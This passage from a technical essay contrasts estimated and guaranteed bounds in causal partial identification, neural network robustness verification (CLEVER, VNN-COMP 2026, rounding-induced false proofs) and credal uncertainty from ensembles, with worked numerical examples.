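Zaffalon and colleagues also give a probability that the range is nearly complete. Suppose k runs produced a range of width L, and the true interval extends beyond it by x at the bottom and y at the top. If each run lands uniformly at random in the true interval, all k of them fall within the observed range with probability

(L / (L + x + y))^k.

Large gaps would therefore make the observed results unlikely. With a uniform prior on the two gaps, the probability that neither exceeds εL is approximately

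1 + (1 + 2ε)^(2−k) − 2(1 + ε)^(2−k).

The full formula divides this by a number that is close to 1 unless the range covers most of the scale from 0 to 1.

The 2020 paper reports 95% credibility after 20 runs for an error of 17% at each end. The formula as printed gives only 89% after 20 runs and reaches 95% after 26. For an error of 10%, the formula gives 68% after 20 runs and 98% after 50.

The assumptions matter more than this slip. The formula requires runs that are independent and uniform over the true interval, as *Bounding Counterfactuals under Selection Bias* (2022) acknowledges, but nothing in the algorithm makes them uniform. Suppose 99% of restarts in the drug example ended between 0.24 and 0.28. There would then be an 82% chance that twenty restarts all landed there. If they did, widening the range of their results by 17% at each end would put its top at 0.287 at most, and the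 formula would give 89% credibility to an interval that excludes the true maximum of 0.3.

The 2023 version replaces the uniform distribution with a beta distribution, which can concentrate in the middle or at the ends. But Zaffalon and colleagues estimate its shape from the same runs and take its endpoints from the widened range they want to test. They describe the result as a "probabilistic guarantee" that the widened range is an outer approximation. This is a credibility statement that holds if the model of the restarts is right, so it is not a sound bound, however many restarts the analyst makes.

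The method looks accurate in tests. In 2020 Zaffalon and colleagues tried it on 460 models built from chains of 5, 7 or 10 two-valued variables, and the root-mean-square error of the bounds fell below 0.01 within 20 runs. In 2023 they used 101 models with more varied graphs and divided the error by the width of the true interval. Fewer than 200 runs brought this relative error below 0.1 for most models. For an interval 0.1 wide, as in the drug example, a relative error of 0.1 is an error of 0.01, the same level as in the 2020 tests, so the later tests suggest that 20 runs will often be too few.

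Most of these later comparisons also lacked an exact answer. Only 39 of the 101 models could be translated directly into credal networks, and exact computation was practical only for those with fewer than ten variables. For the rest, the reference was the range from more than 300 runs of the same algorithm, widened with the formula above. Both the estimate and the reference would therefore miss any region that the runs rarely reach.

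Zaffalon and colleagues used 71 restarts to compute the PNS of five possible causes of shortness of breath in the Asia network, a standard medical example for which exact results are available. For four causes, the range from the restarts matched the exact interval to two decimal places. For smoking, the restarts gave 0.24 to 0.51, while the exact interval was 0.23 to 0.53. An error of 0.02 may not matter to a doctor comparing causes, but if a safety limit were 0.52, the estimated maximum would fall below it even though the exact maximum exceeds it.

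In another application, they asked what would help terminally ill cancer patients to die at home rather than in hospital. One unobserved variable had 65,536 states, too many for the credal-network algorithms. The 160 restarts took about 75 minutes. The PNS ranged from 0.30 to 0.31 for home assistance, from 0.03 to 0.10 for the patient's awareness of dying, and from 0.06 to 0.10 for the family's awareness. They concluded that home assistance should clearly come first. The large difference makes this plausible, but proving it would require a guaranteed lower bound for home assistance that is higher than the guaranteed upper bounds for the other two.

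Despite the later tests, *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025), a thesis that compares several bounding algorithms, repeats the claim that around 20 runs are typically enough for high accuracy. It also calls the fitted models a "representative sample" of all the plausible ones. The analyst doesn't know whether they are representative, because the starting points and the algorithm together determine where the runs end.

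### An outer bound at any stopping time

*An Automated Approach to Causal Inference in Discrete Settings* (Duarte, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2023) works toward the bounds from both sides at once. It proves that essentially every causal question about discrete variables can be written as a polynomial program, which maximizes or minimizes a polynomial subject to polynomial constraints. The unknowns are the shares of response types, like a, b, c and d above, and the constraints come from the data and the analyst's assumptions. The shares are multiplied together when a question involves several independent influences.

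The algorithm uses compatible models, called primal points, only for the inner estimate, because an ordinary optimizer can stop at a local optimum. For the outer bound, it encloses the polynomial between two simpler functions, one always above it and one always below, and tightens this envelope by branch and bound.

A small extension of the drug example illustrates the process. Take two patients whose types are independent. The probability that the drug makes the difference for exactly one of them is 2b(1 − b), and since b lies between 0.2 and 0.3, the exact interval is 0.32 to 0.42. For a simple outer bound, the analyst can let b and 1 − b take their extreme values separately. Over the whole range this gives at most 2 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.48 and at least 2 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.28. She then splits the range of b into equal parts and takes the midpoint of each part for the inner estimate:

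| Parts | Inner estimate | Outer bound | Looseness ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 only | 0.280 to 0.480 | undefined |
| 2 | 0.349 to 0.399 | 0.300 to 0.450 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.335 to 0.410 | 0.310 to 0.435 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.327 to 0.415 | 0.315 to 0.428 | 0.29 |

If she tolerates a probability of up to 0.44, she can stop at four parts with a proof that the probability never exceeds that limit. At a limit of 0.415, she would need more parts to reach a verdict, which would be "unsafe" because the true maximum is 0.42.

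The last column is the measure Duarte and colleagues report alongside their bounds. It is the width of the outer interval divided by the width of the inner one, minus 1. Like the optimization gap, it is 0 when the two sides meet, and a positive value doesn't show which side is far from the true value. Because the measure is undefined when the inner interval has zero width, the user can also stop the program once the outer interval is narrow enough.

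In one of Duarte and colleagues' simulated examples, both the treatment and the outcome are missing for some people, and whether an outcome is missing depends on its value. A widely used formula by the economist Charles Manski puts the average effect of the treatment between −0.72 and 0.40, so the effect could be positive or negative. As the computation runs, Duarte and colleagues' outer bounds narrow to a single value, −0.25, which means the data and the causal graph determine the effect. Stopping early would have given a wider interval that still contained −0.25.

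The method found exact bounds within seconds for all the examples in the paper. However, the general problem is NP-hard, and some patterns of overlapping unobserved influences quickly make the program intractable. In those cases, Duarte and colleagues suggest merging several influences into one that may affect all the variables concerned. This relaxation can loosen the bounds.

### The data are a sample too

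Both methods use observed frequencies as constraints. Frequencies from a limited number of patients differ somewhat from the true probabilities, so the credal set may not contain the true model.

Zaffalon and colleagues illustrate the danger with a study of 700 patients. A published formula, applied to the study's data, gives an upper bound of 0.015 on the PNS of a treatment for recovery. They construct a model that could have produced the same data and has a PNS of 0.15, ten times the bound. Under their model 47% of treated women recover, whereas in the data 1 of 110 did. The chance of so few recoveries is below 10^−28. They call such data "not at all unlikely" under the model because the log-likelihoods of two models have a ratio of 0.71, but that ratio indicates little about how probable the data are. The example proves that the bound can fail in principle, but not that it is likely to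 fail with these data.

Duarte and colleagues deal with sampling error by enlarging the credal set. With 1,000 observations, for example, they would replace an observed frequency of 0.113 with a range of 0.073 to 0.163 for the true probability. If such ranges contain all the true probabilities with 95% confidence and the other assumptions are correct, the resulting bounds hold with at least 95% confidence. They tested the method on 1,000 simulated datasets for each of several sample sizes, and the widened bounds contained the exact bounds every time.

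Their simulations also include a case with a wrong assumption. People in a trial do not always take the treatment assigned to them, and some even do the opposite. The true average effect is −0.25. If the analyst allows the assignment to affect the outcome directly, the bounds are −0.63 and 0.37. If she correctly rules this out, they shrink to −0.55 and −0.15, so the effect must be negative. If she also assumes, wrongly, that nobody does the opposite of the assignment, the algorithm finds no model that fits. The usual estimator gives no warning and estimates the effect among people who follow their assignment at −0.74, about twice the true value of −0.36.

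A wrong assumption doesn't always empty the credal set, so this check can't catch every mistake. Further experiments can shrink the set more reliably by adding constraints. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) uses the polynomial program of Duarte and colleagues and enters the result of each experiment as a constraint.

### Neural networks and penalties

Some recent methods represent the unknown parts of a causal model with neural networks and train the networks to make the counterfactual probability as high or as low as the data allow. *Estimating Causal Bounds from Observational Data With Neural Generative Models* (2026) does this for discrete variables by adding a penalty for disagreement with the data. It repeats the optimization with several settings of the penalty and extrapolates the results to the point where the model must fit the data exactly.

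The drug example makes the extrapolation easy to follow. Suppose the penalty is the squared error in the two bleeding rates (the paper uses a different measure, energy distance), and the method maximizes

λb − penalty,

where λ sets how much a higher PNS is worth. The best solution raises the treated bleeding rate slightly above the observed 0.3 and gives b = 0.3 + λ/2. With λ = 0.04 the answer is 0.32, and with λ = 0.02 it is 0.31. A straight line through these two points reaches 0.30 at λ = 0, the correct upper bound. The paper proves that in general the estimate changes linearly with the penalty setting to first order, as long as the solutions follow a smooth path.

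Before the extrapolation, the value comes from a model that doesn't quite fit the data, so it can be above the true maximum. It can also be too low if training stops at a local optimum, and extrapolating from such solutions gives the wrong limit. The final number may therefore be too high or too low, which makes it neither an inner estimate nor an outer bound.

The paper claims that its extrapolated bounds were consistently more accurate than those of the other neural methods it tested, and competitive with analytical ones. It also says that they recover the true bounds "within the neural model family", and that the user must find a range of penalties in which the solutions behave regularly. These claims concern accuracy in simulations and don't guarantee that the bounds will hold for a new problem.

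*Consistency of Neural Causal Partial Identification* (2024) notes that, until recently, nobody had established whether the optimized values from such methods approach the true bounds when variables are not discrete. A proof that they do would still apply only in the limit, so an analyst could not tell from it whether her own result lies above or below the true bound.

*Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (2026) trains a network once, on synthetic examples from a very broad range of causal models, to predict the interval directly from new data. This saves the computing time of running a new optimization for each question. But the network doesn't provide a compatible model that attains a predicted endpoint or an inequality that proves it, so the prediction alone can't support a verdict of "unsafe" or "safe". An analyst could use the prediction to decide where a solver with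 valid outer bounds should look first.

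## Neural network robustness: estimates and verifiers taken for guarantees

Neural networks produced the bounds in the causal problems, but in this section they are the systems an analyst wants to bound. An image classifier can label a photograph correctly but mislabel a copy that looks the same to a person. Researchers call such a copy an adversarial example. The analyst wants to know whether one exists within a permitted range, such as all images in which no colour value differs from the original by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

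This is a question about an upper probability. If the analyst assumes nothing about how the changes arise, her credal set contains every distribution over the permitted images. Its corners are the point distributions, each of which puts all its weight on one image. The classifier errs with probability 0 or 1 under a point distribution, so the upper probability is 1 if there is even one permitted image the classifier gets wrong, however rare such images are, and 0 otherwise.

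In this field, an attack is a search for a harmful image. If it succeeds, the inner estimate is 1, so the upper probability is also 1. If it fails, the inner estimate is 0, but the upper probability may still be 1. A proof that no permitted image changes the classifier's answer gives an outer bound of 0. With neither a harmful image nor a proof, the outer bound stays at 1 and the verdict is "undecided".

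Many results give a distance, the size of the smallest harmful change. A successful attack gives an upper limit on this distance, and a certificate gives a lower limit. Overstating the lower limit is the dangerous error, because harmful changes then count as safe.

### How CLEVER turns gradients into a safety margin

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposed CLEVER, a score that estimates this lower limit. At the time, exact verification could take hours for one input to a network of a few hundred neurons, but CLEVER worked on full-sized image classifiers.

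The score starts from a correct theorem. A classifier computes a number for each class and picks the class with the highest one. Let g(x) be the margin between the chosen class and a rival class, so that the answer can switch to the rival only if g falls to 0. If the margin has the Lipschitz constant L, it cannot reach 0 within a distance of

g(x₀) / L

from the original input x₀. The constant L is the largest gradient norm, or steepness, of g in a region around x₀. The analyst can easily calculate the steepness at any one point, but finding its maximum over the region is hard.

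CLEVER estimates the maximum in three steps:

1. It draws 500 batches of 1,024 random points from a ball of radius R around the input (R was 5 in the experiments) and computes the steepness at each point.
2. It keeps the largest value from each batch and fits a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima. This distribution has a finite upper end, which serves as the estimate of L.
3. It divides g(x₀) by the estimate and reports the result, or R if that is smaller.

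The second step uses extreme value theory, which describes how the maxima of large samples behave. It is meant to improve on taking the largest sampled value, which can never exceed L. But the fitted endpoint can also be below L, and since L is in the denominator, an estimate that is too low makes the score too high.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A classifier has 3,072 inputs, the number of values in a small colour image, and the region contains all changes of length up to 5. The margin starts at 12 and depends on only one input. If that input rises by t, the margin falls to 12 − t − t²/2, so the steepness is 1 + t. If the input falls, the margin grows with a steepness of 1. The largest steepness in the region is 6, so the theorem guarantees safety up to a distance of 12/6 = 2. The smallest harmful change has length 4, where the margin is 12 − 4 − 8 = 0.

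A random point in the ball rarely changes any one input by much, because its distance from the center is spread over all 3,072 inputs. The relevant input changes with a standard deviation of about 0.09. Its largest rise over all 512,000 draws is typically about 0.42, which gives a steepness of 1.42. The batch maxima closely follow a reverse Weibull distribution that ends at roughly 1.6. Dividing 12 by 1.6 gives 7.5, so the CLEVER score is capped at its ceiling of 5, although a change of 4 is enough to cause an error.

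Weng and colleagues tested the fit and found the maxima consistent with a reverse Weibull distribution for nearly all images. The maxima in the example would normally pass this test too. The test checks the distribution where there are data, but the score depends on where the distribution ends.

Weng and colleagues' own results include scores that were too high. For Inception-v3, a large image classifier, an attack found harmful changes smaller than the score for 15% to 25% of the images, depending on which wrong class the attack aimed for. They note that these differences were fairly small. The differences were larger for a small network with one hidden layer, trained on CIFAR-10 images. When the attack aimed for the second most likely class, the harmful changes had an average length of 0.262, but the average score was 0.599. For most of the other networks, the average score was below the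 average length of the harmful changes, so CLEVER may still be useful for comparing networks, but it is not a reliable lower limit for a particular image.

### Goodfellow's objection and the reply

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, made the general objection that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." His counterexample adds a staircase function that rounds each input to one of 255 levels per unit before it reaches the network. This barely changes the image or the network's answers. But the staircase is flat almost everywhere, so the gradients CLEVER samples are all zero, and CLEVER treats a fragile network as if its output never changed.

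CLEVER's theorem does not allow the jumps in a staircase, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a very steep ramp. If the ramps take up one part in 10^12 of each step, the chance that any of the 512,000 samples lands on a ramp in any of the 3,072 inputs is about 0.16%. But the true L can be up to 10^12 times as large as before. A valid bound based on it would guarantee almost nothing, even though the network is about as robust as it was without the staircase.

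He also points out that digital computers round every number, so any function they compute is either constant or has jumps. Rounding can also turn a small gradient into an exact zero. CLEVER can't detect this, so a user who gets a high score can't tell whether the network is robust or the method has failed.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that they intended the score for designers who know how their network processes its input. Such a designer can ignore the staircase and use the gradients of the network behind it. The researchers tested this on a 121-layer classifier. For randomly chosen target classes, the average score fell from 0.356 to 0.262 with coarser input colours and to 0.278 with JPEG compression, so this processing no longer made the network look safer. They concluded that their results "remedy the concerns".

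The reply deals with a staircase that the user knows about, and Goodfellow had already allowed that such a user might get reasonable estimates. The reply does not address his main point, that random samples can miss the steepest part of a function. Inception-v3 had no staircase or other added defence, and its scores were still too high for some images.

Software documentation can make such an estimate look like a guarantee. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), a software library's manual, says that CLEVER constructs its score so that no change to the input smaller than the score produces the target class. The same passage says that the algorithm estimates the Lipschitz constant, but a user who reads only the first statement would take the score for a certificate. A later review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), more accurately describes the method as a way to estimate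 a Lipschitz constant by sampling gradients.

### What certified methods prove now

Certified methods replace sampling with a relaxation of the network. For example, a very small network might have an input x between −1 and 1 and compute two hidden values, max(0, x) and max(0, −x). Its margin is 1.5 minus the sum of those values.

The simplest outer bound treats the hidden values separately. Each is at most 1, so the margin is at least 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. This bound doesn't prove robustness, which requires a positive margin. The relaxation allows both hidden values to equal 1, although no input produces that combination, much as the circuit relaxation allowed the second pump two different probabilities of running.

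A better relaxation keeps track of x by placing a straight line above each hidden value. For every x from −1 to 1,

max(0, x) ≤ (1 + x)/2 and max(0, −x) ≤ (1 − x)/2.

When the analyst adds the two lines, x cancels, so the sum is at most 1 and the margin is at least 0.5. The classifier is therefore right for every permitted input, and the outer bound on the upper probability of error is 0. Branch and bound gives the same result without the lines. If she splits the range at x = 0, then in each half one hidden value is 0 and the other is at most 1, so the margin is at least 0.5.

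The verifier α,β-CROWN combines lines of this kind with branch and bound, and runs on graphics processors. It won the 2026 edition of an annual competition, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). It solved 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 problems, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by counterexample. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Researchers at Stony Brook University had built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

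Verification has become much faster. The ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 neurons each and advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions, originally took between seconds and days per problem to verify, and some runs never finished. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 problems in the ACAS Xu set within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. α,β-CROWN also proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some allow changes to only a single pixel.

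Proofs are still hard to obtain for many images. Ladner and colleagues report results for six networks whose designers trained them to be easy to certify. α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images:

| Images and permitted change per colour value | Network | Right on unchanged images | Certified | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
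| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

The certified share is a valid lower limit on the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every permitted change. For the wide network in the second row, the true share may be from 60.3% to 74.6%, because the verifier ran out of time on some images and the network may or may not be robust on them. For the standard network in the first row, it is between 66.0% and 72.6%. More computing might therefore show that the wide network is more robust.

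### Who checks the proofs?

A sound method can still give a false certificate if the program that implements it has a bug, and the competition can detect this only in some cases. The organizers check the counterexample that a tool must supply when it reports a violation, but tools supply no evidence when they report a proof. The organizers count a reported proof as correct unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. This is a sensible way to settle disagreements, but a false proof still counts as correct if no tool refutes it.

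For small vision transformers, the verifier ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, and the next best tool reported 123. The designers of these problems had removed the images on which a strong attack succeeded, and they warn that the remaining images may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the main track. Its 200 proofs may all be right, but the competition could not confirm them.

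SobolBox is a clearer case of an inner estimate that counted as a proof. It samples inputs, searches near the most promising ones and records the range of outputs it finds. If that range contains no violation, it reports that the property holds. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". The organizers still listed 204 of them as verified. In one group of 21 problems about generated images, SobolBox received credit for nine such answers, although the strongest tools proved only eight properties. It also got two problems in that group wrong.

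In the main track, the organizers counted 94 wrong answers from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum, and one each from α,β-CROWN and CORA. Vibecheck and PyRAT had none. Agate had 955, which its developer attributes partly to a late bug that spoiled its counterexamples. The totals include invalid or missing counterexamples as well as false proofs, so they do not measure unsoundness alone.

Testing a verifier's proofs properly requires knowing the right answer in advance. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024) built networks with known counterexamples. They trained each network to be wrong at a few chosen inputs and robust almost everywhere else, so that ordinary attacks would not find the errors. The errors need to be hidden because many verifiers run a quick attack first, and if it succeeds, the part of the program that constructs proofs never runs and goes untested. The collection has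 26 networks and 206 hidden counterexamples. A verifier that reports a proof for a problem with one of these counterexamples is certainly wrong.

The 2026 competition included 60 problems of this kind, proposed by the α,β-CROWN team. Only some of them contain hidden counterexamples:

| Tool | Proofs counted as correct | Counterexamples found | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
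| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |

SuperSimple looks for counterexamples with projected gradient descent, a standard attack. It found none, though at least 45 of the problems had one. An analyst relying on that attack would have had an inner estimate of 0 for every problem, when the upper probability was 1 for at least three quarters of them. SuperSimple reported no false results, because it returns "unknown" when it has neither a counterexample nor a proof.

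Weak duality provides a less demanding test. If a network produces an output outside the range its verifier computed, the verifier has a bug. ACT includes this check, but the check can only expose errors that the sampled inputs happen to reveal, and ACT still gave wrong answers.

### How rounding can make a certificate false

Even a program without bugs can produce a false certificate if it ignores its own rounding errors. Suppose a verifier has to show that the margin

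4 × 2/3 − 2.667

is positive. The exact value is about −0.0003, so the property fails. A computer that keeps three decimals and rounds to the nearest one stores 2/3 as 0.667. It then gets 2.668 − 2.667 = 0.001 and reports a proof. Real computers keep many more digits, but large networks involve millions of operations, and the margin may be very small.

Rounding also makes counterexamples harder to check. Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small margin, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted a slightly relaxed version of it, and both answers could count as correct. Since 2026, the input has had to satisfy the specification exactly. If the output misses it by at most 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but the counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference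 program that computes the output also rounds, so borderline cases can still depend on the software.

Outward rounding prevents this kind of false proof. The verifier computes a lower and an upper limit for every quantity, rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up. In the example, 2/3 lies between 0.666 and 0.667, so the margin lies between 2.664 − 2.667 = −0.003 and 2.668 − 2.667 = 0.001. The range includes negative values, so the verifier returns "undecided". Outward rounding makes the bound somewhat looser, which can also turn a correct "safe" into "undecided".

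Verifiers that use linear programs have a related problem, because a fast solver returns only an approximate solution. In the damage example from the beginning, the line X/5 proved that the probability of harm is at most 0.2. Suppose a solver returns 0.1999X instead. At X = 5 this line reaches only 0.9995 instead of 1, so it is not a valid certificate, and the bound it suggests, 0.1999, is below the upper probability. Arnold Neumaier and Oleg Shcherbina showed how to turn an approximate dual solution into a safe bound.

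The analyst can repair the certificate without solving the problem again. The line falls short of the indicator by at most 0.0005, so she raises it by that amount everywhere. The new line, 0.0005 + 0.1999X, is valid, and because the mean damage is at most 1, it gives a bound of 0.2004. This bound is slightly looser than the exact answer but still sound, provided she rounds the shortfall up when she computes it. The repair works because the probabilities add up to 1, which limits how much a small error in the certificate can change the bound. In a general linear program, known limits on the variables serve the same purpose.

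A verifier can also output its proof for a separate program to check. For the small network above, the proof would list the two halves of the range and an inequality for each. The checker would confirm that the halves cover every x from −1 to 1 and that both inequalities hold, using exact fractions if necessary. Because the checker doesn't have to search for the proof, it can be much shorter than the verifier and easier to inspect. As long as the checker is correct, a bug in the verifier might make a proof fail but could not produce a false certificate. This would be especially useful for a program like Vibecheck, which an AI system largely wrote. The competition does not yet require such proofs, and Ladner and colleagues list them as a longer-term goal.

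### When the deployed network differs from the verified one

Outward rounding, safe dual bounds and checked proofs all establish facts about a network that computes with exact numbers. The deployed network rounds its results, which can therefore depend on the order of operations. In single precision, a common number format with about seven significant digits, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, and subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A verifier could correctly prove that the exact answer is 1 while the deployed network computes 0.

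Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the network computed in exact arithmetic, from practical soundness, which concerns the network as it runs. They prove that a theoretically sound verifier may not be practically sound, even if it uses interval analysis to account for its own rounding. They also build networks whose behavior depends on the order and precision of the arithmetic, and every verifier they test gives wrong results on these networks.

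These networks were designed to deceive, so the result does not show how often an ordinary network would violate its certificate by accident. But it matters whenever the supplier benefits from passing the test. A regulator who receives a network and a valid proof would not know whether the proof covers the system in operation.

In terms of upper probabilities, the set that the verifier covers is too small, because it contains every permitted input but only one way of doing the arithmetic. The verifier could allow for every result that the deployed hardware might produce at each step, but Szász and colleagues argue that this requires much more computation. The operator could instead restrict the deployed system to one fixed order of operations and precision, so the verifier has to cover only those. That may slow the system, because graphics processors often save time by changing the order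 of additions.

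## Ensembles and Bayesian neural networks: sets of predictions built from samples

A robustness certificate covers one trained network. But training is partly random, so a second run on the same data with different starting weights often produces a network that gives different probabilities for the same input. Many researchers use this disagreement to measure how uncertain a prediction is.

A developer can get several networks in two common ways. She can train a deep ensemble, which is a handful of separate networks with different random starting points. Or she can train a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights, called the posterior, and draw ordinary networks from that distribution. Developers usually average the networks' predictions. They can instead build a credal set from the separate predictions, but the set's upper probability of harm then depends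 on which networks they happened to train or draw.

### Mixtures or intervals

The simplest credal set is the convex hull of the predictions, which contains the predictions and all their mixtures. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (González-García, Chau and colleagues, 2026) points out that the upper probability of any event is then the largest probability that any one of the networks gives it.

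Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Wrapper of Model Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation in Classification*, use an interval for each class instead. In their example, three models predict tomorrow's weather:

| | Rainy | Sunny | Cloudy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Model 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Model 3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Interval | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.7 |

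The credal set contains every distribution whose three probabilities all lie within their intervals. When the user needs a single prediction, the wrapper sets each class's probability the same fraction of the way up its interval, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The lower ends add up to 0.4 and the widths to 1.6, so the fraction is (1 − 0.4)/1.6 = 0.375. This gives 0.325 for rain, 0.2875 for sun and 0.3875 for cloud.

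The interval set always contains the convex hull, and with four or more classes it can give a higher upper probability. Suppose a car's camera must recognize what is ahead, and two networks disagree:

| | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Car | Empty road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Network 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Both networks, and every mixture of them, give a probability of 0.4 that the object is a pedestrian or a cyclist. The intervals also allow a distribution with 0.3 for each of these classes and 0.2 for each of the others, which raises the upper probability to 0.6. The intervals are therefore a relaxation of the hull, and 0.6 is a sound outer bound for these two networks and their mixtures.

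Wang and colleagues reject the hull partly because it takes too much computation. The procedure they describe computes a lower probability for each of the 2^C events that C classes allow, which is infeasible for 100 classes. But an analyst who cares about one harmful event needs only the largest of the networks' probabilities for that event.

### What the credal wrapper improves

Wang and colleagues mostly used five networks or five posterior draws, and they say most papers use no more than that. Their main test was whether the uncertainty score is higher for images unlike the training data. For example, a classifier trained to recognize animals and vehicles should be less certain about a photograph of a house number.

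The scores use entropy, which is 0 when a prediction is certain and 1 bit when it is split evenly between two classes. The standard measure of disagreement is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. The wrapper's measure is the highest entropy in the credal set minus the lowest. Wang and colleagues also tested total uncertainty, which the standard method measures as the entropy of the averaged prediction and the wrapper measures as the highest entropy in the set.

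The following results are for ensembles of five ResNet-50 networks. Each figure is the percentage of pairs in which the unfamiliar image gets a higher score than the familiar one, so guessing would give 50.

| Familiar, unfamiliar images | Disagreement: averaging | Disagreement: wrapper | Total: averaging | Total: wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 89.6 | 93.8 | 94.8 | 95.4 |
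| CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | 86.9 | 88.8 | 88.8 | 89.3 |
| CIFAR-100, house numbers | 73.8 | 80.2 | 78.5 | 80.7 |
| CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | 78.8 | 81.0 | 80.8 | 81.5 |
| ImageNet, ImageNet-O | 65.7 | 66.2 | 50.2 | 54.9 |

The wrapper did better in every comparison. In the first row, however, the total entropy of the plain average beats the wrapper's disagreement score, so switching scores could have produced much of that improvement without a credal set.

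The wrapper's single prediction was also better calibrated on corrupted images: its confidence was closer to its accuracy. For ensembles of VGG16, a smaller network type, the calibration error fell from 0.314 to 0.200 on corrupted images but rose from 0.015 to 0.033 on uncorrupted ones.

These are claims about ranking images and about calibration. Wang and colleagues don't claim to have proved that the true class probabilities lie inside the intervals. They say that a credal set "amounts to constraints on the unknown exact distribution", which a reader could easily take for a guarantee, but five predictions can't establish such constraints. The terms "lower and upper probabilities" could be misread in the same way. In *probly* (2026), which describes a software library with a version of the wrapper, they are the smallest and largest values from ten networks. For any set that also includes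 other networks, the largest of those ten values is only an inner estimate.

### The chance that a sixth network gives a higher value

Suppose five networks give a harmful outcome probabilities of 0.02, 0.05, 0.03, 0.08 and 0.04, so the upper end of the interval is 0.08. If the developer trains a sixth network, how likely is it to give a probability above 0.08?

Wang and colleagues don't treat the members of an ensemble as draws from a distribution, so the answer needs an extra assumption. If the developer runs the same program on the same data with a fresh random seed each time, the six networks are exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference. Ignoring ties, each is equally likely to give the highest of the six values, so the sixth exceeds the maximum of the first five with probability 1/6. It is just as likely to fall below their minimum, so it lands outside the interval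 for this outcome with probability 1/3.

With N networks, the chance that the next one gives a higher value than all of them is 1/(N + 1), or about 9% for ten networks and 4% for 25. These figures are averages over all the sets of networks she might have trained, and the chance may be much higher for the particular five she has. The sample-size formula from the accident chain accounts for this. With five networks, she can be 95% confident only that at most 45% of the networks her program might produce would exceed her maximum of 0.08. Neither calculation limits how far above 0.08 they might go.

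Training more networks doesn't make the interval settle on a useful range either. Wang and colleagues note that if posterior draws can produce any prediction, the intervals keep widening with more draws, and in the limit the credal set contains every distribution. The upper probability of harm is then 1. An interval from five draws is narrower only because five draws rarely include the networks with extreme predictions.

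To get a meaningful upper probability, the analyst must first define the set of networks. She might include every network whose error on the training data is within some limit of the best network's error. Her five networks would still give only an inner estimate for this set, but she could improve the estimate by training a network to predict the highest probability of harm it can for the given input while keeping its training error within the limit.

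### When all the networks make the same mistake

Jeevankumar, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Wrapper for Uncertainty Modelling in Sparse Geological Data*, tested the wrapper on simulated landscapes with ore deposits, where they knew the true probability of finding ore at every location. They trained small ensembles on simulated drilling surveys, and retrained the same type of model many times on fresh data to see where its predictions were actually unreliable.

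With two to five ensemble members, the width of the wrapper's interval ranked the locations more accurately than averaging did, by 0.06 to 0.07 in rank correlation. For the main type of model, this advantage disappeared at about ten members, and at 40 averaging was better. The advantage was the same with 100 survey samples as with 500, so the wrapper seems to compensate for having few networks, not for having little data. Wang and colleagues found that the advantage persisted with 25 networks and even with 1,000 posterior draws, but they measured the detection of unfamiliar images.

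In the two-class simulations, the entropy score that Wang and colleagues used had a correlation of about zero with the right ranking, because it depends too much on where the interval lies. If the networks' predictions range from 0.4 to 0.6, the entropy varies by only 0.03 bits. If they range from 0.05 to 0.15, it varies by 0.32 bits, although the interval is half as wide. Jeevankumar and colleagues found that the score improves with more classes, and the tests on images had at least ten.

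No measure of disagreement among the networks can detect an error they all share. In an example from Jeevankumar and colleagues, a drilling survey never samples the barren granite next to an ore body, and the networks all make the same mistake of predicting that the ore continues into the granite.

The same thing can happen with a probability of harm. Suppose the true value is 0.3, and five networks give 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The average squared error splits into two parts:

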